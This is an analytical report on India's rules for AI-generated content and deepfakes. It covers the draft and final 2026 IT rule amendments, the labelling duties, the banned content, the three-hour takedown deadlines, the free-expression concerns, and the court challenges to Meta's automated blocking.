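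*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that labels could also put creators off disclosing their use of AI, because some studies find that people engage less with content that carries an AI label. Users still tend to value labels and want them, which is a reason to have them even if they do little against fraud. Krishnan's limited claim holds up reasonably well, but the evidence that labels protect against deepfakes made to deceive is much weaker.

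### What other groups asked for

Rights groups shared objections raised at the roundtable, so these did not come only from companies with costs to avoid. CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of overbroad censorship and a chilling effect on lawful speech. WITNESS, another rights group, wanted a risk-based approach much like the one roundtable participants described.

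WITNESS would have limited the definition to content that software substantially produces or changes and that is intended or reasonably likely to mislead people about its origin or authenticity. Captioning, translation, restoration and accessibility tools would be exempt unless they changed the meaning or were likely to deceive. This test gives the right result for both videos, and a better result for the financial adviser than a list of subjects does. But platforms would have to judge meaning and likely deception, which is harder than recording whether someone used AI.

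WITNESS proposed replacing the 10% overlay with icons or similar markings that point to provenance metadata. It also wanted MeitY to withdraw the duty to verify uploads. Under its proposal, the makers and users of AI systems would attach the provenance data, and platforms would only have to preserve and display it. A platform would not be liable if the data had never been attached.

IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit that works on technology and social justice, agreed that detectors are inaccurate and that people who want to deceive will not declare it. It drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Because much of the harm comes from how far a video spreads, IT for Change wanted large platforms to do more to stop harmful content spreading, including:

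- "circuit breakers" that curb the spread of harmful synthetic content
- limits on how often repeat offenders can post, and on what they can earn
- regular assessments of whether recommendation algorithms amplify harmful content
- trained human moderators who know the language and local context

These measures are more likely than a label to limit the damage from the fraudster's video, because slowing its spread does not depend on his honesty or on viewers' scepticism. They still face the detection problem, since someone has to decide that the video is harmful, but a moderator who sees a minister promising to double people's savings can recognise a scam without knowing which software made it. A circuit breaker that trips too easily would also hold back genuine news, and the measures would not help much if the fraudster bought advertisements.

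IT for Change also raised a problem that does not appear in the roundtable account. By placing duties on AI generators in rules for intermediaries, MeitY might have implied that generators were intermediaries. Their makers could then claim safe harbour for their own systems' output just by labelling it. IT for Change asked MeitY to expressly exclude generators and regulate them under a separate AI law. WITNESS also wanted a separate law. Krishnan said in January that the government did not rule one out but considered existing laws adequate for now.

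DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* comes closest to combining the two approaches. The policy consultancy proposed three risk tiers, with minimal disclosure for creative AI content and immediate removal and referral to the police for malicious deepfakes. Under that scheme, the finance minister's clone would be removed without having to be labelled first.

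## The rules adopted in February 2026: removal deadlines, platform liability and free expression

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February, giving platforms ten days to comply. On 26 February it published a correction, the Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026), because the rules had cited India's new code of criminal procedure but not the new penal code in two places.

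Like the draft, the final rules require labels, user declarations and checks, and platforms that don't comply can lose safe harbour. The final rules also cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order to three hours, which the draft had not proposed. Most of the controversy since then has been about removal rather than labels.

### What became of the roundtable's requests

Participants at The Dialogue's roundtable had asked for a clearer definition of SGI, and MeitY narrowed it. SGI now covers only audio and visual material that looks or sounds real and portrays a person or event in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes*. The definition no longer includes text. The law firm thinks that obvious parody may also be excluded, but that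 satire, re-enactments and embellished footage might or might not be, because people differ in what they take for real.

The rules also include the exemption participants had wanted for routine and accessibility uses. It covers colour correction, noise reduction and subtitles, provided they do not materially change the content, so the cook who cleaned up her sound and added captions no longer needs a label. The dubbed advertisement may still need one, because translation is exempt only if the software does not change the material part of the original, and cloning an actor's voice to speak Tamil arguably does.

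Platform representatives had objected to what The Tribune called "rigid, format-specific mandates", and MeitY dropped the 10% rule. A label must now be prominent and easy to notice, and the intermediary chooses its size and format. For audio, the notice comes at the start, so a clip from the middle of a podcast still has no notice.

Participants had asked for shared provenance standards in place of heavy detection duties, but they got little of this. MeitY does require intermediaries to embed permanent metadata or another technical marker where feasible, and large platforms may use metadata in their checks. But it kept user declarations and technical verification, and it made the detection duties heavier than in the draft. Services that let people make or share SGI must now use technical measures, including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing banned kinds.

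The rules partly met the request for risk tiers. There are now two tiers, SGI that MeitY bans and SGI that it permits with a label, but the permitted tier isn't graded further. A realistic synthetic voice reading a bedtime story and a lawful AI-made political advertisement both need a prominent label. Advertisers' fear of "liability dumping" also remains, because users still have to declare SGI. Nishith Desai Associates expect platforms to treat a false declaration as a breach of their terms, so a creator could lose her account.

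No source credits The Dialogue with any of the changes, and other organisations had sought similar ones. WITNESS had asked for much the same exemptions and for an end to the 10% overlay. The Indian Governance and Policy Project considered the labelling requirement technically unrealistic and wanted MeitY to exclude minor and assistive edits, according to Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*. Nishith Desai Associates, which also sent comments, writes that MeitY seems to have adopted several suggestions that it and others made.

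Neither Rizvi nor The Dialogue appears to have commented publicly on the adopted rules. Rizvi had said of the draft that smaller platforms would not have to label synthetic media that users brought from elsewhere, but this may no longer hold. The draft's general labelling duty applied to services that let people create or alter SGI, and the final version also covers services that let people publish or share it. Nishith Desai Associates think this could reach even messaging apps and cloud storage. On that reading, a small network would have to label a synthetic video that a user had made elsewhere. However, only large platforms must ask users to declare whether content is synthetic and check their answers, so it is unclear how the small network would know that the video needed a label.

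### Banned content and the loss of safe harbour

MeitY bans four kinds of SGI outright:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and other sexually explicit or privacy-invasive content
- forged documents and false electronic records
- content about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- deceptive depictions of a real event, or of a real person's identity, voice, conduct or statements

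The fraudster's clone of the finance minister belongs to the last group. The draft would have required a platform that detected the clone to label it. The adopted rules require the platform to act against it, which is close to what DeepStrat proposed.

According to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that these "sweeping new prohibitions" had not been in the draft. Much of what the list covers was already unlawful or against the IT Rules. The bigger change is the duty to prevent such content, because platforms have to use software to assess whether a depiction is deceptive before anyone complains.

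As in the draft, a large platform risks losing its safe harbour if it "knowingly" permits SGI that breaks the rules or fails to act on it. It need only take reasonable and proportionate measures to verify declarations, so the network should keep its protection if the fraudster's video gets past a decent detector. But the rules do not define knowledge, and Nishith Desai Associates find it unclear whether an inadvertent miss could be enough to lose that protection. If three users have reported the video but no moderator has looked at it yet, a court following *Shreya Singhal* might say that the network does not know of it until an official order arrives, though the network's lawyers would probably not want to rely on that.

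As in the draft, a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content under the rules, even if software does the removing, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. Platforms therefore risk losing that protection if they leave a doubtful post up, but risk almost nothing if they wrongly take it down. For the same reason, Nishith Desai Associates expect cautious platforms to label too much.

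### The new deadlines

MeitY shortened the time limits for complaints as well as for official orders.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint from someone shown nude or in a sexual act, or impersonated | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Request to remove most other content that the IT Rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
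| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that receives a removal order at 23:00 on Monday must now comply by 02:00 on Tuesday. Under the old limit it had until 11:00 on Wednesday, which was enough time to ask a lawyer and query the order. Now it needs people who can assess the order under Indian law in the middle of the night, or it has to comply without assessing it.

The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, synthetic or not. ThePrint points out that it was missing from the draft, although India's 2014 consultation policy requires ministries to publish draft rules and collect comments. The Dialogue's guests could not have objected to it in December 2025, because MeitY had not proposed it publicly.

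### The free-expression argument and the government's reply

Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful speech because they cannot check it in time. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, writes that parody, satire and political commentary are likely to be removed, since it is hard to tell a deepfake from protected expression in a few hours. Singh adds that the government must now give reasons in its notices, but that platforms and users have little chance to contest them before the content comes down.

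The two-hour limit may be the greater danger to satire, because no official has to be involved. A politician who appears in a satirical deepfake can complain of impersonation, and the platform then has two hours to decide whether the complaint is valid. A court might well find that there was no impersonation because the satire was obvious, but by then it would no longer be topical. Satirists who post anonymously also risk being identified. According to Vikaspedia, the possible consequences of unlawful SGI include disclosing the user's identity to the complainant, where the law requires it and with due process.

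The evidence that liability causes over-removal is weaker than critics suggest. ThePrint cites studies in which 99.7% of deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube were lawful. The figures match research on Germany's online hate speech law, not on Indian rules. Deleted comments also include spam and abuse that platforms remove under their own policies. To show that liability caused the deletions, researchers would need to compare them with deletions before the law or in a country without such a law.

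Government officials reply that the old 36-hour limit was too long once content had gone viral, Singh reports. For an intimate image, an investment scam or a forged speech on the eve of an election, they are surely right. Even *From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion article in The Week that says the rules "still miss the point", calls the concern about deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud "both real and urgent".

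But the three hours begin only when the order arrives. If an agency takes two days to notice a fake and write its order, the new limit cuts the fake's maximum time online from 84 hours to 51. The agency could save as much time by working faster, without shortening the platform's review. The officials' reason also does not explain why the limit covers content that is not spreading, such as an article from last year. A three-hour limit for only the banned kinds of SGI would have addressed most of their concern with less harm to other speech.

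### The April 2026 proposal

In April 2026 MeitY proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video. Any clip cut from the video would then keep the label.

No available evidence shows that MeitY had adopted the proposal by early December 2026. In August, Singh still described the standard as a flexible prominence requirement.

Rights groups were more concerned that month with a separate, broader draft, the Second Amendment Rules. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) called for the draft's immediate withdrawal. In Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), Jayshree Bajoria argued that the government had cited fake news and hate speech to justify earlier amendments but had used them "to target dissent".

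### Enforcement and court challenges

Before February 2026, the IT Rules asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that the February amendment to rule 4(4) requires them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under rule 3(1)(d), the provision for official orders. A platform that fails to do so risks losing its safe harbour.

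Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the increase to automatic detection of "100% identical copies", not to more government orders. This is plausible, because government agencies sent only about 298,000 links to all platforms combined between March and July, so copies probably account for most of Meta's total. Still, the agencies sent nearly 2,000 links a day, and the three-hour limit applies to official orders however many there are.

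None of these figures separates deepfakes from other content. The government still continued to present the shorter deadlines as a measure against deepfakes, as in the official statement reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). It is unknown whether deepfakes have become rarer or are being removed faster since February.

Several restrictions in the autumn of 2026 affected political speech and reporting. Instagram restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October, Sinha writes, and in November the digital rights group SFLC.in found that Meta was withholding posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former president of the opposition Congress party. Instagram also took down two reels in which the legal news site LiveLaw reported on Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw went to the Delhi High Court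 to have them restored and to challenge rule 4(4), and on 19 November the court issued notice, asking the other side to respond, according to LiveLaw (2026).

The youth wing of the Congress party filed its own petition on 25 November. It alleges that Meta uses the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). The blocked posts included birthday greetings and wedding invitations. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, argued that the challenge to the law was a dispute with the central government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

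A birthday greeting is unlikely to be an exact copy of a post that an agency ordered Meta to remove. Meta's software may be matching a single photograph from the removed post and blocking everything else that contains it. If so, Meta is going further than rule 4(4) requires, and the court could order it to fix its software without changing the rule. Meta has called the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

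But exact matching would cause its own problems. A fact-checker who reposts a fake to debunk it may upload an identical file, and software that compares only files cannot detect the difference in purpose. Matching also repeats any mistake in the original order. If a police officer wrongly has a cartoon taken down, the platform must block every identical copy without an official reviewing any of them.
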